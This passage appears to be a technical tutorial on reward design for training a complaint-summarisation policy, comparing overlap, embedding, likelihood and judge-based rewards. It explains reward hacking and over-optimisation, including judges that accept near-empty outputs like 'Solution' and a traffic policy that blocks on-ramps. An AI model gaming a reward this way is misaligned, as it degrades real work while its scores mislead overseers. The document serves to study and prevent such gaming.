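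The subtraction also changes which output would score highest. If all the embeddings have length 1, the reward equals 2a · (b − g), where · is the dot product. This is largest when the output's embedding points in the direction of b − g, rather than that of the label. Suppose the label's cosine with the average text is 0.5. An output identical to the label then gets 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1. An output pointing exactly along b − g would get 2, although its cosine with the label is only 0.5.

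There may be no real summary with that embedding, but the reward keeps rising for some distance beyond the label, towards text less typical than anything the staff wrote. A policy could get a higher reward by exaggerating whatever is unusual about a complaint and leaving out the ordinary facts that every summary needs. Subtracting only a fraction of the similarity to the average text would reduce this effect. If the fraction is a fifth and the label's cosine with the average is again 0.5, the best direction has a cosine of about 0.98 with the label.

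## Scoring by the label's likelihood or by a judge that reads the label

Word overlap and embeddings both measure how close an output is to its label. A likelihood reward instead measures the probability the policy assigns to the label after writing out its reasoning. Another option is to show the output and the label to a second language model, the judge, which decides whether they agree.

### The label's probability after the policy's reasoning

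Many models reason in writing before they answer, and good reasoning should make the right answer more probable. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, turn this idea into a reward called VeriFree:

1. The policy reads the input and writes its reasoning.
2. The training program puts the label where the policy's own answer would go.
3. The policy processes the combined text once, which gives a probability for each token of the label.
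4. The product of these probabilities is the reward.

If z is the reasoning,

r(z, ℓ) = π(ℓ | x, z)

In step 2, the last character before the answer can merge with the answer's first characters into a single token, so the label's tokens differ from those the policy would have produced. Zhou and colleagues cut the text one character earlier to avoid this, and training was unstable when they did not.

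This reward has the same average over the policy's reasoning as the exact-match reward derived earlier, but it is less noisy. Suppose one line of reasoning gives the label a probability of 0.10 and another gives it 0.02. If the policy wrote one answer after each, both answers would probably be wrong and get an exact-match reward of 0. VeriFree gives rewards of 0.10 and 0.02, so the better reasoning immediately gets a higher reward.

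The update makes reasoning more likely if it scored above the average of the other samples. It also makes the label more likely after each line of reasoning, in proportion to the reward. Zhou and colleagues give an example in which the reasoning concludes that there are seven apples but the label is 6. The probability of "6" is then low, and so is the reward, so the update hardly teaches the policy to write "6" after reasoning that leads to 7.

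A likelihood reward does not depend on the answer that the policy would have written. If the retailer's policy writes a case summary without reasoning first, every sample gets the same reward, π(ℓ | x), so comparing samples provides no training signal. The update then only raises the label's probability, which is a weighted form of supervised fine-tuning.

### Product, mean or logarithm

The product is only one way to combine the label's token probabilities. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses the mean instead. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compares the product and the mean with the logarithm of the product. Suppose a label has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01. The other rows of the table show the effect of raising one of these probabilities by 0.09.

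| Token probabilities | Product | Mean | Logarithm of the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.60 | −4.8 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.10 | 0.081 | 0.63 | −2.5 |
| 0.99, 0.9, 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.63 | −4.7 |

The mean rises by 0.03 in both cases, so it gives as much credit for making a likely token slightly more certain as for making an unlikely token ten times as likely. The product and its logarithm give nearly all the credit to improving the unlikely token. But the product, like the chance of an exact match, is close to zero whenever a label is long, while its logarithm still changes noticeably when a token improves.

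Yu and colleagues chose the mean because a single unexpected synonym can make the product of the token probabilities very small. But the mean also gives a single important word little influence. Suppose the policy's reasoning wrongly concludes that the dishwasher customer will accept a third visit, and the probability of "refuses" in a 20-token label falls from 0.9 to 0.01. The mean falls by only 0.04, while the logarithm falls by 4.5. The logarithm would fall just as far if the unexpected word were a harmless synonym, so none of the three formulas distinguishes an error from a different choice of words.

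Yu and colleagues also subtract the score that the label gets without reasoning, and set negative results to zero. The subtraction alone doesn't affect GRPO's advantages, but setting negative results to zero can, because it gives the same reward to all reasoning that makes the label less probable than it is without reasoning. The reward applies to the policy's whole output, including the answer that the label replaced during scoring. If the reasoning is sound but the final answer is wrong, both can therefore get full credit.

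### Results on short answers

Zhou and colleagues trained on about 61,000 examples from many subjects, all with labels shorter than seven tokens. They compared VeriFree with a reward from a 1.5-billion-parameter judge on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, accuracy rose from 59.8% to 67.2% with VeriFree and to 65.9% with the judge. With the two smaller models, the methods were within about half a percentage point of each other. VeriFree can therefore match a small judge on short answers, but the experiment doesn't show how it compares with a strong one.

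Yu and colleagues checked their reward against human verdicts on 50 general questions. A rule-based checker ranked correct answers above wrong ones with an AUC of 0.61, and the same 1.5-billion-parameter judge reached 0.69. The mean token probability reached about 0.90, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards.

After training, the advantage was much smaller. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model averaged 53.6% over seven benchmarks when trained with the mean probability, 52.6% with a rule-based reward and 52.0% with the judge. When Yu and colleagues replaced the mean with the product, accuracy on TheoremQA, a test of applying theorems, fell from 55.4% to 33.5%. Unlike Zhou and colleagues, they hadn't limited the length of the labels, so the drop shows how badly the product works on unfiltered data.

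Kwiatkowski and colleagues tested all three formulas under the same conditions, on two 3-billion-parameter models and two sets of mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the models always chose the most likely next token.

| Model and dataset | Before training | Right-or-wrong reward | Product | Mean | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 17.1 | 42.7 | 44.2 | 44.0 | 43.3 |
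| Qwen, MATH | 21.2 | 55.9 | 56.5 | 57.4 | 56.8 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | 10.1 | 28.6 | 31.8 | 30.8 | 32.4 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 14.0 | 38.3 | 38.7 | 39.2 | 37.9 |

The choice of formula barely matters here, but it matters more when the model picks tokens at random in proportion to their probability. On DeepScaleR, the Llama model sampled this way scored 28.5% after training on the product and 18.0% after training on the logarithm. The logarithm heavily penalises giving the label almost no probability, so the model learns to keep some probability on several plausible answers, and random sampling often picks a wrong one. A builder who trains on the logarithm should therefore turn off random sampling when the model is in use.

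### Results on long answers

The same researchers also trained on about 50,000 mathematical proofs and on Alpaca, a collection of about 50,000 general requests with mostly long answers. Neither has an automatic check for correctness, so they measured the average log-probability of the labels' tokens, where closer to zero is better. The last column shows how many tokens of reasoning the policy wrote before and after training on the logarithm.

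| Model and dataset | Before training | Product | Mean | Logarithm | Supervised | Reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, proofs | −1.29 | −1.29 | −1.12 | −1.11 | −1.11 | 474 → 9 |
| Qwen, proofs | −1.18 | −1.19 | −1.02 | −1.02 | −1.02 | 226 → 5 |
| Llama, Alpaca | −1.35 | −1.58 | −0.95 | −0.94 | −0.94 | 134 → 14 |
| Qwen, Alpaca | −1.40 | −1.30 | −0.90 | −0.89 | −0.89 | 84 → 17 |

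Models trained on the product learned nothing from the proofs, and the Llama model got worse on Alpaca. Training on the logarithm matched supervised fine-tuning almost exactly, but only because the policy stopped reasoning. The few reasoning tokens left include formatting, so the training had in effect become supervised fine-tuning. Training on the mean shortened the reasoning nearly as much.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that training shortened the reasoning, probably because shorter reasoning already tended to go with a more probable label in the untrained models. The reasoning later became longer again on short mathematics answers, but not on long answers. A stronger KL penalty or a penalty for short reasoning kept the reasoning long but made the labels less probable. Tang and colleagues did beat supervised fine-tuning on long answers with a related reward, after training for about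 ten times as long.

Nobody judged the text these models wrote, so the results show only how well the models predict the labels. Even so, the retailer would gain little from a likelihood reward, because condensing a complaint needs little reasoning, the labels are too long for the product of token probabilities to work as a reward, and supervised fine-tuning reaches the same likelihood with much less compute.

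### The label's probability given the policy's own answer

Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, bring the policy's own answer back into the calculation. The policy writes M lines of reasoning, z₁ to z_M, for the same question. The reward for an answer a is

r(a, ℓ) = Σⱼ π(a | x, zⱼ) · π(ℓ | x, zⱼ) / Σⱼ π(a | x, zⱼ)

This is a weighted average of the label's probability. Reasoning that makes the answer *a* likely gets a large weight, so *a* scores well if the reasoning that leads to it also tends to lead to the label. Suppose the label has probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05 after three lines of reasoning. An answer with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 after the same three lines gets a reward of 0.365. An answer with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.8 gets 0.095.

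In one training example, the label was the number 14. The answer 14 scored 0.752, 13 scored 0.313 and 94 scored 0.00004. Xiao and colleagues point to how close 13 is to 14, but the formula doesn't measure numerical distance. The answer 13 gets credit because the policy assigns a substantial probability to both 13 and 14 after the same reasoning, perhaps because it is uncertain whether to count the last item. Any other mistake that the policy often makes in place of the right answer would get credit too.

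The method handles short paraphrases better than VeriFree does. When asked whether quantum physics is deterministic, the policy wrote 16 answers in ten wordings. The label was "No", and all 16 answers earned some reward, whereas an exact match would have rewarded only the bare "No".

Xiao and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on 50,000 university-level questions outside mathematics. The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks, and training time for the smaller model on four GPUs.

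| Reward | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 46.5% | 49.5% | 45 hours |
| Rule-based check | 47.6% | 51.7% | 55 hours |
| VeriFree | 44.9% | 48.4% | 59 hours |
| Small trained judge | 47.7% | 51.8% | 58 hours |
| Conditional expectation, M = 16 | 48.7% | 52.3% | 67 hours |

The new reward beat the small judge by a point or less, too little to show which is better. With M = 4 it took 56 hours and reached 48.0% on the smaller model. VeriFree did worse than exact match, although in theory the two have the same average. Yu and colleagues also got a weak result when they reproduced VeriFree. These two disappointing reproductions are a reason to treat Zhou and colleagues' own figures with caution, even though both groups were promoting rival methods.

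Most of the benefit disappears when answers are long. A 20-word summary is usually far more probable after the reasoning that produced it than after any other, so nearly all the weight falls on that reasoning and the reward becomes the same as VeriFree's. If the model doesn't reason before answering, every answer again gets the same reward, π(ℓ | x).

### Judges with the label in view

A judge can compare a whole summary with its label. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025), the judge receives the question, the label and the last line of the output, and replies yes or no. The reward can be *binary*, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no, or *graded*, which is the probability that the judge assigns to yes. If that probability is 0.7, a binary reward based on a sampled verdict is 1 about 70% of the time, while the graded reward is always 0.7.

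They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 30,000 examples of school mathematics and 30,000 college exam questions from many subjects. The mathematics labels in their tests averaged 34 to 54 words, unusually long for this kind of experiment, because many included explanations or several sub-answers. One judge was a general model with 72 billion parameters. The other had 7 billion parameters and was trained on 160,000 of the larger model's verdicts. The results below, in percent correct, are for the simplest of their three training algorithms.

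| Training | Mathematics | College subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4 | 15.0 |
| Supervised | 45.7 | 23.1 |
| Reward if the output contains the label | 57.2 | 24.2 |
| Share of words in common | 41.7 | 20.3 |
| Large judge, binary | 62.7 | 26.6 |
| Large judge, graded | 62.3 | 30.3 |
| Small judge, binary | 62.5 | 27.3 |
| Small judge, graded | 62.2 | 31.2 |

Rewarding shared words lowered the mathematics score below that of the untrained model. Su and colleagues suspect that correct outputs earned less reward when they contained extra words. Training with either judge gave much better results, and the small judge worked as well as the large one. Graded verdicts helped on college subjects with this algorithm and one other, but not with the third, so the evidence for them is weaker than it appears from the table.

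The small judge was trained on the large judge's verdicts, and the large judge also marked the tests. A policy that had learned to exploit the large judge's mistakes would therefore have scored well. GPT-4o agreed closely with the large judge's marking, which makes widespread error unlikely, but no human checked the trained models' answers.

### How accurate the judges are

*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested judges against human verdicts. It used 1,000 questions, each with a label, one correct output and one wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. The best judge, gpt-oss-120b, was right 95.9% of the time. GPT-4o-mini scored 92.9%, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model 61.0%, and a rule-based checker for mathematics 67.0%.

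Removing the label reduced Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 95.8% to 78.9%, and most other judges lost between 5 and 19 points. Judges were less accurate when they had to compare meanings than when the answer was a specific word or name. On comparisons of meaning, Qwen3-32B scored 90.4% and Llama 3.3 70B scored 69.9%.

A harder test contains 1,000 outputs on which five strong judges had split three to two. Of these, 709 are wrong, so a judge that rejected everything would score 70.9%. The best score in the results table is 87.9%, although the paper's text still gives 72.4%. GPT-4o scored 72.6%, barely better than rejecting everything, and Qwen2.5-72B, which Su and colleagues used as their large judge, scored 62.4%. Qwen2.5-72B was one of the five judges whose disagreements selected the test, which partly explains its low score. But Yan and colleagues also observed that larger models tend to accept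 wrong answers.

Yan and colleagues left out proofs and open-ended questions, so none of these figures applies directly to case summaries. A summary can be right about the leak and wrong about the refund, but it gets only a single yes or no.

### Rubrics written from the label

A *rubric* breaks the verdict into parts. Someone, or a language model, reads each label and lists what a good output must contain, with a weight for each item. A judge then decides whether the output meets each criterion. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a common way to combine the verdicts:

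r = Σ wₖvₖ / (sum of the positive weights)

Here vₖ is 1 if the output meets criterion k and 0 otherwise, and wₖ is its weight. Negative weights penalise faults. The table applies a possible rubric for the dishwasher label to the three summaries from the word-overlap comparison.

| Criterion | Weight | Paraphrase | Near copy | Padded copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 3 March as the delivery date | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
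| Mentions the leak | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Reports two failed visits | 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| States that the customer wants a refund | 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| States that she refuses a third visit | 3 | yes | no | yes |
| States that she accepts a third visit | −5 | no | yes | no |
| Adds sentences without facts | −1 | no | no | yes |
| **Reward** | | **1.0** | **0.2** | **0.9** |

If the judge gets every criterion right, the paraphrase would rank first with a GRPO advantage of 0.84, followed by the padded copy at 0.56 and the harmful near copy at −1.40. BLEU ranked the three in the opposite order.

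The label helps the rubric's writer know what matters. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison in which models trained on rubrics written from labels scored 35.9 on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, against 32.0 with rubrics written without labels. A rubric can still omit a criterion, and a more accurate judge won't fix the omission. Judges also make mistakes on individual criteria. In another study in the survey, a weak judge credited 10.3% of unmet medical criteria and 19.8% of unmet scientific ones. It also rejected 6.8% of the medical criteria and 4.4% of the scientific criteria that the outputs did meet.

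The retailer could have a language model draft the rubrics once, before training, and have staff check a sample of them. The main recurring work is judging every sampled summary against about seven criteria, although one request to the judge can cover all the criteria for a summary.

### Judges that accept nearly empty answers

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a more basic fault, which they discovered when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy's outputs had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens and consisted of openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted them even though it could see the label.

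They then gave a range of judges ten nearly empty answers to questions from five datasets. The answers included a blank space, a colon and several openings of this kind. The table shows how often each judge accepted them.

| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 12.6% | 31.0% |
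| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Su and colleagues' small judge | 1.1% | 11.5% |

High accuracy on normal answers doesn't show that a judge will reject nearly empty ones. Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human verdicts on normal answers almost as well as GPT-4o did, but it accepted nearly empty answers more than four times as often. Newer judges may make this mistake less often, and a builder can check in minutes by sending these ten answers to the chosen judge with a few hundred labels.

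Of the repairs that Zhao and colleagues tried, further training worked best. They took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, marked them as wrong and added them to the 160,000 verdicts that Su and colleagues had used. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on this mixture accepted 0.1% of the nearly empty answers, and how often it agreed with people on normal answers barely changed. Zhao and colleagues didn't test this judge as a reward in a new training run.

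Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt also helped, but only on some tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it cut Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate from 87.6% to zero. On a set of general reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Asking the judge to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts was unreliable. The average rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for the large Qwen judge but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for the small one.

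Gupta and Joshi describe a later repair that researchers did test during training. The researchers searched for tokens that a judge wrongly accepted and trained the judge to reject them. Over ten runs, the average number of wrongly accepted outputs fell from 655 to 42, and none of the eight collapses seen with the original judges recurred. A new search still found tokens that the repaired judges accepted between 8.75% and 31% of the time. Such tokens matter mainly if the policy learns to produce them.

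In the runs behind that repair, 88% of the wrongly accepted outputs were empty. A program that gives zero to any summary under five words before judging would have caught those with almost no computation. It would not catch a summary of normal length that contains nothing useful, so the retailer would still need a judge that can pass the test that uses nearly empty answers.

### The four kinds of reward compared

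For case summaries, scoring against a rubric written from the label is the most promising of these rewards, because the rubric can give a decisive fact more weight than the wording around it. Likelihood rewards suit tasks where long reasoning leads to an answer only a few tokens long.

| Reward | Cost per output | Suitable answer length | Tolerance of paraphrase | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
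| Word overlap | Almost nothing | Any, if labels and outputs are similar in length | Low; better with several labels | A wrong fact can cost less than a harmless rewording |
| Embeddings | One pass through an embedding model, often a small one | Up to the embedding model's limit, with labels and outputs of similar length | High | A changed "not", name or date may barely move the score |
| Likelihood | One extra pass through the policy; more for conditional expectation | A few tokens, after written reasoning | Low; higher for conditional expectation on short answers | On long labels, it fails to learn or turns into supervised fine-tuning |
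| Judge with the label | A verdict from a second language model, or one per criterion | Any the judge can read, though tests mostly cover short answers | High | It can accept wrong or nearly empty answers |

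## Why quality can fall while the similarity score rises

The weaknesses described so far concern how a reward scores existing outputs. Training changes those outputs, and it can raise the average score while making the summaries worse, for three reasons. First, a vague compromise between several good answers may have the highest expected score. Second, favouring high-scoring outputs also favours some whose scores are too high by mistake. Third, training can lead the policy to kinds of text for which a higher score no longer means higher quality. It helps to know which cause applies, because a KL penalty restrains a policy that drifts into strange text but barely discourages a vague compromise.

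### A vague summary can have the best expected score

The policy has to write its summary without seeing the label. Suppose three summaries of a complaint would be equally good: A leads with the refund, B with the failed repairs and C with the customer's lost pay. Which of them is on file depends on who handled the complaint, and nothing in the complaint reveals that. The probabilities are 0.4 for A, 0.35 for B and 0.25 for C, and any two of the three have a similarity of 0.3. A policy that always writes A has an average score of

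0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.58

A vague summary, V, might read, "Customer has had trouble with a dishwasher and is asking for help." If its similarity to each good summary is 0.7, it scores 0.7 whichever one is used as the stored example.

| What the policy writes | Average score |
|---|---|
| Always A | 0.58 |
| Always B | 0.55 |
| Always C | 0.48 |
| A, B and C as often as staff write them | 0.54 |
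| Always V | 0.70 |

Perfect supervised fine-tuning would produce the policy in the fourth row, which scores lower than always writing A and much lower than always writing V. A caseworker would rather have any of the three good summaries than V. The similarity score is still accurate, because V is fairly similar to all three.

These numbers are possible for embeddings. If all embeddings have length 1, an output's average cosine with the labels is the dot product of its embedding and the labels' average embedding. This is highest when the output's embedding points in the same direction as that average. The direction equally close to A, B and C has a cosine of 0.73 with each.

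In a GRPO group containing A, B, C and V, the rewards are 1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.7 when the label on file is A, which gives advantages of 1.44, −0.93, −0.93 and 0.42. V's advantage is 0.42 whichever label is on file. A's is 1.44 in the 40% of cases where A is on file and −0.93 in the rest, so it averages only 0.02. The averages for B and C are negative. Training therefore reinforces V the most on average, even though V never has the highest score in its group.

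The compromise, V, scores higher than the most common answer when V's similarity to the good answers exceeds p + (1 − p)s, where p is the probability of the most common answer and s is the similarity between good answers. If staff wrote A 90% of the time, always writing A would score 0.93, which is higher than V's score. Raising the similarities to the fourth power also makes A score higher, at 0.40 compared with 0.24 for V. But a steeper reward is closer to exact matching, so it gives less guidance to a policy whose outputs are still far from the label.

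*Minimum Bayes risk decoding*, a way of choosing among a trained model's outputs, uses the same calculation. It samples several outputs, compares each with the others and returns the one with the highest average similarity. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024) describes this output as the most central sample. If two outputs count as similar only when they match exactly, the method becomes majority voting, as *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (2025) explains. Reinforcement learning on a similarity score also favours outputs with a high average similarity, but to the labels rather than to the model's own samples.

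Consensus often helps, because an output that disagrees with all the others is often a mistake. *It's MBR All the Way Down* (2023) reports that, with enough samples, minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding almost always beats taking a single sample or searching for the most probable text. But consensus can hurt when a task allows several different good answers. *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2025) gives the example of a request to summarise a book, where the answer could be a sentence, several paragraphs or a list of topics. The output closest to all of these on average may be a poor example of each.

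Decoding has one protection that training lacks. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) points out that methods that compare texts can do no better than the best output in the sample. If the model rarely writes anything like V, decoding will rarely return it. A trained policy, however, can learn to write V increasingly often, starting from a few early examples.

### Selecting high scores also selects errors

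Even when only one answer is right, the score will contain some error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the simplest case, in which the score is the true quality plus an independent error. If both have normal distributions, an output that scores x above the average has an expected quality of

x · Var(quality) / ( Var(quality) + Var(error) )

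above the average. Suppose differences in quality and accidents of wording each shift the cosine by a standard deviation of 0.01. Half of a high scorer's lead is then real, and the other half is luck. As training makes the outputs more alike, the spread in quality may shrink to 0.005 while the error stays at 0.01. The real share then drops to a fifth. A rising reward curve therefore overstates the improvement, and probably overstates it more as training goes on.

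This effect cannot by itself make quality fall. The real share is always positive, so a higher score means a higher expected quality. The proof assumes that errors are normally distributed or confined to a narrow range. If a score is occasionally wrong by a huge amount, the result could be different, because the highest scores might be nearly all error.

Averaging hides this problem when people use ROUGE or BLEU to evaluate whole systems. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019) compared ROUGE with human ratings of 2,500 summaries. ROUGE scores averaged over many documents rank summarisation systems reliably, but the study found that a summary's own score was little help in identifying whether people liked it.

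If the reward is itself a model trained on comparisons, like the one Lins and Xu trained on cosine ranks, the amount of data limits how much quality can improve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the problem as picking the best of many normally distributed qualities. They prove that the gain in true quality is at most

σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

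Here σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the KL divergence from the starting model, M is the number of comparisons and p is the fraction of all possible outputs that suit a given input. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting model cannot raise this limit. More comparisons raise the limit slowly. If p is 1, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises it by about 37%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction over that range, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as a stand-in for true quality. For their smallest proxy, the best achievable quality followed the square root of log M with an R² of 0.992. The plain logarithm fitted almost as well, at 0.990, so the data are stronger evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula. They selected or reweighted samples from a fixed model and did not train a policy.

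### Training can reach text where the score fails

Quality can fall sharply when the policy finds outputs unlike those on which the score tracked quality. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a traffic simulator in which a policy controls a few self-driving cars. The true goal is to shorten everyone's commute, and the proxy reward is average speed. In ordinary traffic, the two improve together. But the policy trained on speed learned to block the on-ramps to a highway, which kept the highway traffic fast while the cars behind the block waited indefinitely. The true reward fell from −2,280 under ordinary driving to −57,380.

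Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on an on-ramp, so records of ordinary driving would not reveal the problem. Ordinary summaries can hide a similar problem. When the starting model's summary shares many words with the label, it usually includes the right facts, but this link depends on how the starting model writes. A policy can break it by learning to use words that are common in case files whether or not they suit the complaint. The next section describes specific exploits.

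### Formal definitions of gaming

*Gaming*, which papers usually call reward hacking, means raising the proxy reward by exploiting a flaw in it. Over-optimisation is a broader term. The vague summary can cause over-optimisation even if the score measures similarity correctly, because the flaw is in using average similarity to stand for quality.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a strict definition. Let R(π) be a policy's average proxy reward and Q(π) its average true quality. The proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

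R(π) < R(π′) and Q(π) > Q(π′)

In other words, some change of policy would raise the reward and lower the quality. Almost every imperfect reward meets this definition, including some that rank every output correctly. Suppose three summaries have qualities of 0, 0.5 and 1 and scores of 0, 0.8 and 1, so the scores rank them correctly. A policy that always writes the middle summary has an average quality of 0.5 and an average score of 0.8. A policy that writes the best summary 60% of the time and the worst one otherwise averages 0.6 on both. Moving from the second policy to the first raises the score and lowers the quality.

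Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. If the set of possible policies includes a continuous range in every direction, a proxy that scores any policy above another is unhackable only if it ranks them all in the same order as true quality does. We should expect this to apply to language models, because their probabilities are adjustable. For a finite list of policies, other unhackable proxies exist under a condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects, but this is little help in training, which adjusts probabilities gradually.

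The example of a cleaning robot shows why equal weights are a problem. The true values of cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen are 1, 1.5 and 3, but the proxy gives 1 for each room. Cleaning the attic and bedroom therefore scores 2 on the proxy and cleaning only the kitchen scores 1, although the kitchen's true value is higher (3 against 2.5). Word overlap similarly gives a match on "refuses" the same credit as a match on "dishwasher".

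Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward does not always lead to gaming, because training may never produce the harmful change. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore propose a definition closer to practice. In their definition, a proxy is reasonable if it correlates with true quality on the outputs of some base policy, such as the starting model. Gaming occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has lower true quality than that base policy. The retailer can test for this by having staff compare summaries from before and after training.

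### How quality rose and then fell in earlier experiments

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained policies to summarise Reddit posts, using a reward model that predicted which of two summaries people would prefer. They varied the KL penalty to get policies at different distances from the starting model, and had labellers compare each policy's summaries with the posters' own. Summaries improved when policies moved a short distance from the starting model. Further away, the summaries got worse while the reward model predicted further improvement, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

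Human comparisons are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model instead of people and treated its scores as true quality. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with this model and trained smaller proxy reward models on most of them. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 policy against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning or *best-of-n*, which samples n outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

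Two formulas described the change in true quality as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Setting each formula's derivative to zero gives the value of d at which true quality peaks.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Change in quality | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
| Distance at the peak | α / (2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Quality gained at the peak | α² / (4β) | β · e^(α/β − 1) |
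| Distance at which the gain is gone | α / β | e^(α/β) |

In reinforcement learning with α = 1 and β = 0.5, quality peaks at a KL divergence of about 7.4, with a gain of 1.36, and is back to its starting level by a divergence of about 55. Over-optimisation begins at the peak, but gaming, as Laidlaw and colleagues define it, begins only when quality drops below its starting level.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. They link α mainly to the ordinary proxy error that selection picks up, and β to the proxy's failures on unfamiliar text. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so quality peaked later and higher. A 6-billion-parameter policy peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller one, so the better policy did not over-optimise sooner.

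In one of their examples, the question was what is full of holes but still holds water. The proxy ranked "A sponge" highest of 10 answers, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a true score of 0.48. Of 100 answers, it ranked a sentence about a tornado highest, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a true score of −0.34. Single questions do not follow the average curve closely, though, and the top answer out of 30,000 had a true score of 0.55.

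*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these results, but a quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than its exact shape. All these experiments used human preferences or a model's imitation of them, so their values of α and β can't be used to predict where quality will peak when training on BLEU or cosine similarity.

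### Does it help that the label has the highest score?

One could reasonably object that these results don't apply to similarity scores. A reward model's score has no known maximum, and strange text may push it ever higher. But a cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, and the label itself scores 1. A policy that fully maximised the similarity score would therefore write the labels, which competent people wrote.

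This is partly right for the training inputs. With enough repetition, a policy could memorise the labels, although supervised fine-tuning would do the same with less computation. The objection is also strong when the input nearly determines the label, as with a date or a product code. But the retailer wants summaries of new complaints, which have no labels to memorise. The policy has to rely on behaviours that scored well across many complaints, and writing something like V may be one of them.

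The policy is also rewarded long before its outputs reach the maximum score. GRPO reinforces the highest-scoring output in a group even when it is far from the label, and the near copy with "accepts" scores higher on BLEU than a correct paraphrase. With ROUGE recall, a padded copy of the label also gets the maximum score.

Stiennon and colleagues tested this more directly. They sampled up to 2,048 summaries of each post and selected the one with the highest ROUGE score, rather than training on ROUGE. This method had the advantage of using the label, which ROUGE requires and a policy never has on new inputs. Even so, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when they selected with their reward models.

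This happens partly because the labels were not the best summaries. Labellers gave the top mark to 23% of the posters' own summaries and to 45% of those from the best trained policy, so moving closer to such labels cannot keep improving the output. Agreement between ROUGE and the labellers also fell as the summaries improved, from about 57% for pairs from the supervised models to about 50%, no better than chance, for pairs from the policy trained on human preferences. A similarity score is therefore likely to be most useful while the policy writes worse summaries than the staff. If the retailer's staff write better summaries than Reddit users, the score should stay useful for longer.

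### What the KL penalty permits

A KL penalty limits how far training can go, but how much it limits depends on its coefficient, β (unrelated to the β in Gao and colleagues' formulas). By the formula given earlier for the best policy under a raw reward, training multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring of two outputs by e^(gap in reward / β):

| β | Reward gap of 0.01 | Reward gap of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
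| 0.05 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 148 |
| 0.001 | 22,000 | 5 × 10²¹ |

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write either of two summaries, and their scores differ by 0.05. With β at 0.05, the trained policy writes the higher-scoring one 73% of the time. With β at 0.001, that summary becomes e⁵⁰ times as likely as the other, so the policy would practically never write the other. The effect is the same whether the gap reflects better content or an error in the score. Wang and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.001 when they trained on the cosine. A penalty that small permits nearly any change that raises the score, so the limited length of training probably did more than the penalty to keep their policies close to the starting model.

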